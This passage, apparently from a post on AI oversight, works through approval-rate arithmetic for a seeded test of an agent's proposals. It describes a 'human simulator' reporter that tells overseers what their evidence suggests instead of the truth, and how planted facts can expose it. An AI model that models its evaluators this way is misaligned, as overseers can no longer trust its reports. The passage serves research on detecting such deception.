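bad proposals approved: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%

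good proposals approved: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90% = 86%.

The likelihood ratio rises from about 2.3 to 3.9. If 30 percent of proposals are good, the chance that an approved one is good rises from 49 to 63 percent.

The same test can expose a human simulator, because the simulator will answer "hostile" whenever the operator's evidence points that way, with or without the winch. The testers should keep these cases out of training, because a reporter trained on them could learn to predict what the testers know, and would fail again on a fact they don't have. As in any seeded test, they should also include good proposals, here by planting some facts that support the agent's proposal.
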